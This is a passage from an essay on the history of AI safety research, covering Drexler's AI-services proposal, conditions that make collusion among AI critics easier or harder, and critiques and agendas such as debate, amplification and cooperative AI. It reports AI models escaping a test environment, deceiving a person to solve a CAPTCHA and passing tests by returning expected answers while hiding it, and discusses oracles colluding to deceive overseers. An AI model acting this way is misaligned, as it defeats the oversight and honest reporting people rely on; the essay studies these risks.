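A voting paradox named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows how this can happen. Suppose three services have to choose the material for the footbridge. One cares about cost, one about how long the bridge will last, and one about the comfort of the people crossing it. They give the options these utilities:

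| Service | Timber | Steel | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Comfort | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Each service has a consistent ranking. The cost service, for example, ranks timber first, steel second and concrete third. If the services vote on two materials at a time, timber beats steel by two votes to one, because the cost and comfort services rank it higher. Steel beats concrete two to one, with the votes of the cost and lifespan services. But concrete beats timber two to one, with the votes of the lifespan and comfort services.

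The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent with the boat, the car and the piano, so no utility function can represent them.

Drexler's own argument was more general. He noted that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that rational agents can all end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A single agent that cared about both players' scores would never choose that outcome. He added that a client can talk to one member of a group without the others, which isn't possible with a single agent. For instance, the client can ask a critic about a design while its designer is not there.

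There is a good reply to the voting example, which is that clever agents would not settle things by such a clumsy method. They would bargain. The comfort service might accept steel in return for a rubber deck, for instance. If the services reach an efficient bargain, meaning one that nobody can improve for one of them without making it worse for another, and if they can also agree to settle matters by lottery, then their choice maximises some weighted sum of their utilities:

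U(group) = w₁U(cost) + w₂U(lifespan) + w₃U(comfort)

The economist John Harsanyi proved a closely related theorem in 1955. If the preferences of a group and of each its members meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of this kind. If lifespan counts double in the bridge example, timber scores 10 + 0 + 6 = 16, steel scores 6 + 20 + 0 = 26, and concrete scores 0 + 12 + 10 = 22. The group's preferences no longer form a circle, and it ranks the materials as consistently as one agent would.

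This reply works only if the services know what the others want, agree about the probabilities, trust one another to keep a bargain, and keep the same weights from one project to the next. If they renegotiate for each project and the comfort service gains bargaining power, the group will act on a different utility function. Human organisations rarely meet these conditions, but AIs might come closer. Two FairBots that can read each other's code will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and each step towards such cooperation makes a group of agents more like one agent.

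So Drexler was right that a group of rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent, but it might start to if its members get good at making deals. The safety of the footbridge project therefore depends on the designers and critics not making deals with each other.

### Keeping the services from colluding

People could ask several superintelligent oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, to check one another's answers. A common objection was that the oracles would collude to deceive everyone. In a chapter on oracles, Drexler listed conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and argued that good engineering practice tends to produce the conditions that make it harder.

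| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In the footbridge project |
|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | A dozen critics examine each design |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can send a design back |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims | Developers reward designers for good bridges and critics for finding faults |
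| They meet repeatedly and see one another's moves | They make single decisions, mostly out of sight | Critics keep no memory of earlier projects |
| They all know that these things are true | They know little about the situation | Each service receives only what its task requires |

Deception is harder when there are many critics and they differ from one another. Suppose each critic has a 70% chance of going along with a deception. If ten critics decide independently, the chance that they all go along is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are ten copies of one program and see the same evidence, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance stays close to 70%.

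A defender of the older picture could reply that superintelligent oracles could cooperate without communicating. Each might deduce that others like it exist, and all might decide to cooperate for the reasons that lead an agent to cooperate with its own copy. Drexler answered that minds clever enough to deduce this would also deduce that some of the other systems were unlike them and had the job of exposing them, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

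This is a reasonable answer if the critics are different. Drexler listed similar histories among the conditions that make collusion easier, and today's developers often build designers and critics from the same language model. He later suggested that developers could make copies of a model more diverse by training them further and giving them different instructions. Experiments are needed to tell whether that makes the copies different enough, and his chapter doesn't include any.

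### The research he wanted and the risks he conceded

Drexler did not think that AI services would be safe by default, and he proposed research on how to make them safe. He wanted to learn how to define tasks so that an AI has no reason to go beyond them, and which combinations of design and task make an AI behave like a dangerous agent. He thought theorists who study utility-maximising agents could help identify these combinations. He also proposed work on models of human approval. Developers could start with existing methods, invite the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, and then train the model on its mistakes. Such models would have to account for disagreement among people, including about how others should live.

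He also wanted researchers to test the conditions that prevent collusion, and to study how agent-like behaviour might emerge from services that nobody designed as agents. Evolution produced humans from much simpler creatures without anyone intending it, so he took seriously the possibility that competition among AI systems could also produce such behaviour unintentionally.

He conceded many risks:

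- **Dangerous agents.** Services that can build anything can build a superintelligent agent with goals of its own. Drexler expected somebody to do this unless others actively prevented it.
- **Malicious users.** Services would help criminals and aggressive governments as readily as anyone else.
- **Seductive products.** Developers of the chatbot XiaoIce trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. Drexler noted that it did this very well.
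- **Open-ended goals.** People may tell an adaptive system to make as much money as it can, without setting a limit.
- **Speed.** Automated research could bring unemployment, abuse and new weapons sooner than governments expect.

Drexler thought it would be easier to control what AI systems choose to do than how people use them. In his talk he said he worried less about whether organisations would build aligned AI than about whether those organisations were aligned with everyone else's interests.

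### Do agents outperform tools?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* attacked Karnofsky's proposal, and readers of Drexler's report soon raised the same arguments against Drexler's proposal. Agents are faster because they do not wait for people. If human approval takes half the time of each decision a trading program makes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

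Gwern thought agents would be more intelligent as well as faster, because an AI that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This objection is strong against Karnofsky's tools but weaker against Drexler's services, which can act without asking and choose their own data, and whose design other services can improve. Drexler expected people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, as in missile defence and trading. He thought they would keep control of strategy, where there is more time and mistakes are more serious. An AI able to make an excellent decision could also offer people several excellent options.

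The history of chess counts against that last point, because a person who chooses among a computer's excellent moves may only make the play worse. But chess players agree about what counts as winning. The council must choose between a cheap bridge and a comfortable one, which serve different purposes, and engineering skill can't determine which the town should prefer.

### Would services merge into one agent?

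In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that every task could be divided neatly among services. To write his essay, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would understand the view while another wrote about it. If many services needed the same abilities, merging them would be more efficient. If they stayed separate, some overseer would have to assign the work. To manage a long project, that overseer would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so it would closely resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

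Drexler replied that a general agent also has to combine many abilities, and whatever combines them inside the agent could also combine separate services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about how well a divided overseer could compete. Drexler also doubted that anyone could train a single system to do everything. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Text prediction, the objective used to train language models, soon turned out to be most of an answer, because a model that learns to predict almost any text also learns a good deal of chemistry and Greek.

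Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, expected merging for a different reason. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once had overtaken systems that engineers had assembled from parts. Shah thought this would keep happening as data and computing power grew. He expected developers to combine separate services for the hardest tasks of the day, then replace them with a single system once they could train one. Drexler held that separate parts usually make a system more flexible, because developers can reuse them elsewhere. Shah agreed that such systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but still expected the single system to perform better on the tasks it was trained for.

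Ngo also worried that if a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, shareholders might remove the executive and tell the system to maximise the value of their shares. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the usual ones.

Ngo's most important criticism was that Drexler's model might describe the early years well but fail when the danger was greatest. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectual jobs before anyone built a superhuman agent, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually. He thought technical researchers should still concentrate on agents, because they were the larger risk. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes 4.5. Drexler answered that people could use superintelligent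 services to prepare for the first dangerous agents. Ngo remained sceptical of the forecast but valued the model as a research agenda.

### How hard is it to build an agent out of services?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about decision theory and AI safety, questioned whether there would be any time to prepare. In a discussion of Shah's summary, he asked why someone wouldn't build a superintelligent agent as soon as the services existed, by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both access to the internet. Anyone who thought this would let them take over the world before others were ready would have a strong reason to hurry.

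Shah tried to defend Drexler by arguing that a planner and an executor would have no reason to seek power if each had a bounded task. The planner might think for an hour and produce a plan, and the executor might take the next step in it. Dai answered that a plan to cure cancer could still involve deceiving or killing anyone who stood in the way. Shah admitted that he had been wrong to think the combination would be free of such dangers. He still thought it was better to have the dangerous reasoning in a plan, because people or an approval model could inspect it before anyone acted on it. In a single opaque agent, it might stay hidden.

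That advantage protects only people who keep the inspection, and Dai was imagining someone who removes it to save time. Drexler had argued that a general agent, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs, which would have given services a head start. Dai found little evidence in the report that connecting the services would be difficult, and Shah agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

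### Does training produce agents anyway?

MIRI's objection goes further, because it applies even if nobody assembles an agent on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Another OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid what it had done, although neither they nor Anthropic wanted such behavior.

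Drexler had already offered a partial answer in 2019. He argued that training an AI hard on one task limits it, because anything it does outside the task wastes time and computing power and lowers its score. The incidents reveal a gap in this argument, because Claude's cheating took little time or computing power and could raise its score. Training based only on the score would therefore have encouraged it. However, the incidents do not show an AI with a goal that lasts beyond the task. They also support Drexler's case for independent critics, since a critic whose job was to find fake solutions would have had a strong reason to report Claude's.

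MIRI also pointed out that companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their conferences. This demand weakens Drexler's claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value", although he had always expected people to want some agents.

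### Drexler's own review

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and by 2023 language models had changed the field. Drexler then reviewed most of the report chapter by chapter and judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected.

Drexler thought some predictions had come true. Language models can predict what people would approve of, so an AI that tries to serve people can learn that they don't want it to turn the world into paperclips. He remarked that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so consulting the law would help. Developers could also separate learning from action more completely than he had imagined, because a language model learns much about the world from text without acting in it.

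Other parts of the report had fared worse. Drexler had pictured a specialised system for each service, but one language model could translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions. This undercut his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated than a set of services. He considered the problem significant but not decisive, because developers still adapted general models to particular jobs. He also conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and would probably arrive even though services had reduced their value. He found it worrying that a language model can play almost any character, including an AI that plans to conquer the world.

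Drexler was still as critical of safety research as before. He wrote that equating superintelligent AI with a superintelligent agent had received too much weight and had "skewed the balance of alignment research". He took the importance of work on agents for granted, and wanted to broaden the field without reducing that work.

Earlier in 2023 he had adapted his proposal to language models under the name "open agency". People would ask several models for plans, have other models criticise them, choose a plan, and let further models carry it out in small steps that people could monitor and revise. Such an organisation can pursue large, long-term projects, so it has agency in the ordinary sense. It is open because outsiders can see and change how the parts fit together. It has the same structure as the footbridge project, with copies of general models doing most of the jobs.

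### The predictions in 2026

Drexler's best prediction was that developers would automate AI research piece by piece. They have done so, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, has begun. Developers use one model to help create the next, then test and release the new one as a separate product, so the leading models have not advanced by rewriting themselves.

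But Drexler expected the systems that do the research to be different from the products that come out of it, and today they are often the same. A company can sell a model to the public and also use it to write the code that trains its successor. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recalls that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Drexler could rightly reply that the better version is a new system that people chose to build, but an agent used this way is closer to Good's machine than to the collection of narrow research tools in the 2019 report.

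Specialisation has survived in a different form. The strongest models are general, but companies organise them into teams in which one copy plans, others do the work and another checks it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler counts this as support for his view. He observes that systems with many components now dominate and that coordinating them has become central. He also considers most "agentic" AI a way of organising particular tasks. According to the subtitle of an article on his site *AI Prospects*, even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role".

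This makes the theory hard to refute. If a general model that works alone on a program for a day counts as a service because the task has an end, so does almost anything a company could sell. Ngo warned in 2019 that Drexler might be replacing a vague idea of AGI with an equally vague idea of a service. A more useful test is whether the services have brought the safety benefits Drexler promised. A company can read the messages that pass between its agents, limit what each one knows and give a critic the power to stop the work. It has fewer such opportunities with a single opaque agent. But if the planner, the workers and the critic are all copies of one model, they have the same training and may have the same blind spots.

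Wei Dai's objection has held up better than Drexler's answer to it. Drexler hoped that powerful services would exist for some time before general agents did, so that people could use them to prepare. Language models largely eliminated that interval, because a model that answers questions becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop, gives it tools and tells it to continue until the job is done. Defenders can use the same models to find security flaws or monitor other AIs, but they have to do so while agents are already running.

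## Why did most safety research stay with one system at a time?

Drexler blamed the imbalance in alignment research on the habit of equating superintelligent AI with a superintelligent agent. But from 2016, much of the field's work came from machine-learning researchers who did not rely on that idea. They wanted methods they could try on existing systems, and they too studied one system at a time.

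### One robot in an office

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, looked for safety problems that were ready for experiments. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thought that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary and could become too speculative. Their subject was accidents, in which a system does harm that its designer did not intend. They imagined a robot that cleans an office and described five ways it might go wrong:

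- It knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer (a negative side effect).
- It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (a problem of scalable oversight).
- It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
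- It takes habits it learned in the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The robot doesn't have to be powerful or even very clever to do any of this. But each problem is about what the designers of this one robot should have done differently, and other agents matter mainly because the robot might harm them. For example, designers might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to the room since it started. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. Under the heading "Multi-Agent Approaches" they suggested that the robot should learn what the people and machines around it want, so as not to harm their interests, but they did not ask what might happen if many such robots shared a building.

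*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits these five problems with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical agenda, which later led to research on alignment, control and interpretability. Researchers could take up this agenda without considering superintelligence and still adopt its picture of a single robot.

### One human and one robot

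In the same month, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by four researchers at Berkeley (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), did model two agents. It described a game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't know what she wants. Both are rewarded by how much the outcome is worth to the human, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn.

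In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she likes paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot can infer that she is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She can therefore do better by choosing items that show the robot her preferences than by choosing the ones she would make if she were working alone.

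Planning for two agents is usually much harder than planning for one, even when they share a goal. Each has seen things the other has not, so a good plan has to allow for everything that either might have observed. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. But in this game the only private information is θ, the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one imaginary coordinator, who gives instructions to both players, can do as well as any pair of separate plans. If the world has 1,000 possible states and θ has 20 possible values, the coordinator has to consider 20,000 combinations. The coordinator's problem may still be difficult, but researchers already had methods for such single-agent problems.

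Work by a Berkeley team is good evidence that convenient mathematics influenced what researchers studied. The team could solve a game with two agents because it reduces to a problem with one, and that reduction depends on both agents wanting the same thing. The team mentioned a robot that serves several people with competing aims as an interesting extension, but left it for others. They compared this extension to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested players.

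### Learning from people's judgments

The method that had the greatest practical effect also trains one agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The agent then learned to behave in the ways people preferred. It learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours. Developers later used the same approach to make language models helpful and polite.

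Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and explicitly limited it to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different users' preferences, because they believed their method would work whatever the answers were.

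That division of labour makes sense as long as the other questions can wait. Suppose two neighbours are arguing about a fence, and each has an AI assistant that does exactly what its owner wants. Both assistants meet the programme's goal, but the argument may get worse because each neighbour can now send the other ten legal letters a day.

### Debate

People cannot give useful feedback on work they do not understand. Two proposals from 2018 address this problem with several copies of an AI, so they look like research on a society of agents.

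Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to hear every argument about the two places, because each agent will choose the one most likely to defeat the other agent.

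A mathematical example shows why this could help a judge who knows far less than the debaters. Suppose one agent claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰). If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and the opponent says which half. They then divide that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge of limited ability can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

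Real debaters are not perfect and real judges can be fooled, so the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a first test, two agents argued about pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results were encouraging, but a subject like economic policy is much harder to debate than the pixels in a picture.

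The debate takes place during training, and afterwards developers can use just the agent's opening answer. Programs had recently become superhuman at Go and chess in a similar way, by playing against themselves, and people regarded each program as a single player. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also uses debate to train one model. It proves that in a suitable debate, an agent arguing for the correct answer can expect to score higher than its opponent even with limited computing time, and uses this result to justify training by self-play.

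*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 proposal mentions the debaters' opposed interests but does not analyse the game they create. The 2026 paper analyses that game for superintelligent players.

### Amplification

The second proposal uses cooperation where debate uses conflict. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification. Suppose a city wants to know whether to build a tram line:

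1. A person divides the question into easier ones, such as how many passengers would use the line and what it would cost. Copies of an AI answer these, and the person combines the answers.
2. Developers train the AI to predict the person's final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
3. The person starts again on harder questions, now with copies of the improved AI.

If each question is split into three, ten rounds of splitting correspond to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions. Ideally, the AI would learn to answer as an enormous team of people would.

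Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 identical shuffles. Sixteen shuffles are the same as eight followed by another eight, so the question divides easily. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions, while the AI trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. But a hand-written program did the dividing, so the experiment could not show whether people can divide questions about trams.

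Amplification uses a team of copies during training but produces a single AI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the division of labour is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the finished AI may solve the problem in a completely different way. Drexler would have kept the team. In his footbridge project, the council could still question a critic or replace a simulator after the services went on sale.

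The idea was still influential. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of the proposals use the basic framework of iterated amplification.

### A crowd of AIs and an agenda for one

Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the papers on human preferences, debate and amplification, but he thought that one AI taking over the world was probably not how things would go wrong. So researchers did not always choose problems to match their picture of the future.

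In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that the stereotype of an AI catastrophe is a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overcomes humanity. He instead described two slower disasters, both involving AI systems spread throughout the economy.

In the first, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes might get AI systems that suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers, and advisers would manipulate investors too. People might really get richer for a while. There would be no clear moment when control passed from humans to machines. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind its rivals.

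In the second scenario, training accidentally produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because this earns them more responsibility. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes several automated systems to fail, which makes others fail, and people discover that they can no longer manage without such systems. At that point, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep cooperating and might, for example, ignore a general's orders.

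Christiano nevertheless spent his time on methods for aligning individual models, and *What failure looks like* explains why. It presents both disasters as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. The police system pursues the wrong measure and the automated army has aims of its own, so in both cases the danger comes from faults in the individual systems. A method that corrects one model can also correct others, and so can prevent many failures without anyone studying how the systems interact.

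He also preferred this work because he expected essentially the same problems to occur inside one laboratory if takeoff were fast. Research on single models would then be useful whichever picture was right, which makes it attractive to anyone unsure which one is.

Part of Christiano's first disaster could happen even if every AI were reliable, much as traffic jams happen among cars with good brakes. A government with perfectly obedient AI might still tell it to maximise the growth figures because a rival government was doing so. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later disagreed with Christiano about how much danger remains once every AI does what its operator wants. A researcher who expects a world of many AIs can still study one at a time, but has to choose which part of the danger to work on.

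### What Google DeepMind left out

Six years later, Google DeepMind made that choice explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had summarised Drexler's report in 2019, so he knew the case for a world of many services.

The plan sorts dangers into four groups according to what might prevent them. An electricity grid can illustrate all four.

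| Danger | Example | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses an AI to attack the grid | Covers it in detail |
| Misalignment | The AI that runs the grid knowingly hides a fault from its overseers | Covers it in detail |
| Mistakes | The AI overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance | Leaves it to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | A thousand trading programs push up prices, and no single program is at fault | Leaves it out |

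Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. A harm qualifies only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. The trading programs fit the definition if retraining any one of them would leave the other 999 to keep prices high.

They leave these risks out for two reasons. There are very many such risks, and each often needs its own solution. Many of the solutions also require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to provide. They add that their technical work should still help. For example, a government cannot usefully require AIs to obey a rule unless developers know how to train them to obey it.

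The researchers' choice of methods suggests a further reason. They thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training. New institutions usually take longer to set up.

None of this depends on one AI defeating the rest. Shah and colleagues did not expect a modest increase in computing power or research to produce a large, sudden jump in ability. Their plan even uses some AIs to supervise others, as in debate and amplification.

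They also argue that examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned, whereas the other three dangers depend on how and where people use it. This difference is convenient for researchers, but it does not explain what the plan leaves out, because misuse also depends on circumstances and the plan covers it at length. A company can act alone against both misuse and misalignment by retraining its model, monitoring it or restricting who may use it. Structural risks are by definition those that changing a single system would not prevent, so a plan built from changes to a company's own systems was likely to omit them.

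### Counting the papers

Research published by the leading companies shows the same pattern. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that suited it best.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
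| Improving human feedback, including debate and amplification | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
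| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Interacting systems were somewhat less neglected than the count of zero suggests. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and looked for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They acknowledge that this missed relevant work at DeepMind, such as Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate in groups. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which did not describe its work in terms of safety. The count leaves out unpublished research, work at universities and everything since July 2024.

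The table's "Safe by design" category includes agent foundations, the mathematical research that grew most directly out of the picture of a unified optimizer. If that picture had determined what companies studied, they should have published more than two papers in the whole category. Control research, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, also had no papers. By 2025 it was the second line of defence in DeepMind's plan, so a neglected subject can become central within a year when a company can pursue it by itself.

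### What a company gains from safety research

Delaney and colleagues asked what companies could gain from each kind of work. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also produced chatbots that customers liked and that were less likely to insult them. The commercial benefit probably explains some of the 31 papers, though debate and amplification were not yet useful for products.

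Companies had less incentive to study interacting systems. If one company's model causes an accident, the public knows whom to blame, but if five companies' models cause it together, each can blame the other four, and regulators will struggle to write a rule that makes any of them responsible. Rivals might also have to test their models together, which could mean revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law. Customers will want agents that work well with other agents, which gives companies one reason to do the research. Even so, Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress unless governments, universities or charities paid for it.

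Testing groups is also more work. A laboratory can test ten models one at a time, but the same ten models form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 1,013 groups of two or more. Whenever a developer updates one model, 511 of those groups change. A tester could choose the most important combinations, but would have to know which models people were going to use together.

These obstacles made research on groups difficult but not impossible. Melting Pot dates from 2021, and DeepMind employed multi-agent researchers, so a shortage of methods cannot fully explain why its safety researchers focused on single systems.

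### A small community

Another explanation is that safety researchers knew one another, read the same books and relied on the same funders. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes this community as overlapping groups that share values and ways of producing knowledge, and that sustain themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers on the community's forums about making language models safer.

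*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) later drew on the study to warn about monoculture, in which people who trust the same sources are likely to share the same errors. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticises the field's treatment of race, describes a community with shared methods and "overlapping funding networks". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside universities, the field escaped some of the faults of academia and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

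Such a community could pass on a habit of studying single systems. Someone who enters the field through *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* will have read about one superintelligence and one cleaning robot, and may look for a similar problem. But this is a guess, because Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community maintains itself and did not compare research on single systems with research on groups. The FTX Future Fund, a well-known source of money supported by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, came too late to explain how the focus on single systems began. It made its grants in 2022, when the main single-system agendas were at least four years old, and dissolved after his company went bankrupt that year.

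The community was not unanimous either. Christiano expected trouble from many systems at once. Delaney and colleagues also noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research relevant to the safety of interacting AIs. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems* and the papers on human preferences, debate and amplification. Dafoe co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 plan, which leaves out structural risks. Both men evidently took the risks of interaction seriously enough to support research on them elsewhere, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why their companies' safety papers left that research out.

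## What did researchers who expected many powerful AIs work on?

By the end of 2020, research on interacting AIs had its own programmes, mostly outside the companies' safety teams. Three groups published plans that year. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation, studied how powerful AIs might threaten or fight one another. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two academic researchers, sorted the dangers of AI by how many people and how many AIs they involve. Dafoe and his co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a new field called cooperative AI. All three groups worried that AIs could each do what their owners wanted and still leave every owner worse off.

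### Two faithful AIs

Suppose two companies, North and South, fish the same bay, and each lets an AI decide how much to catch. Both AIs are perfectly aligned, so each acts only to maximize its owner's profit. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars a year.

| | South holds back | South overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3 each | North 0, South 5 |
| **North overfishes** | North 5, South 0 | 1 each |

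If South holds back, North's AI can earn 5 by overfishing but only 3 by holding back. If South overfishes, North's AI can earn 1 by overfishing and nothing by holding back. So North's AI overfishes whatever South does. South's AI reasons the same way, and each owner gets 1 when both could have had 3.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which two FairBots cooperate. An inspector who examined either AI would find nothing wrong with it. Retraining only North's AI to hold back would leave North worse off, earning nothing while South earned 5.

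The companies can avoid this outcome by changing the game. If they sign a contract with a fine of 3 for overfishing, a company that cheats earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets for keeping its word. They may not need a contract if they expect to share the bay for years. Suppose each AI holds back until the other cheats, and then overfishes forever. Cheating gains a company 2 this year but loses it 2 in every later year, so it doesn't pay if the arrangement has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year.

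### Why would rational AIs fight?

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a plan for preventing catastrophic failures of this kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked, tries to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale, and thinks threats by powerful AIs, or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of it. Anyone who makes a threat has a reason to choose whatever the victim most wants to avoid, so they might threaten a compassionate AI by threatening to make others suffer.

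The agenda doesn't depend on a particular picture of how AI is built. Clifton wanted it to cover both Drexler's services and the unified agents that worried Bostrom, and he pointed out that people using narrow but powerful tools could also fail to cooperate. A researcher could work on conflict between AIs and still hope for a singleton. Clifton himself preferred, at first sight, a world with one dominant actor, because it would have nobody to fight, though he added that research on the balance of power between states suggests the answer is less simple.

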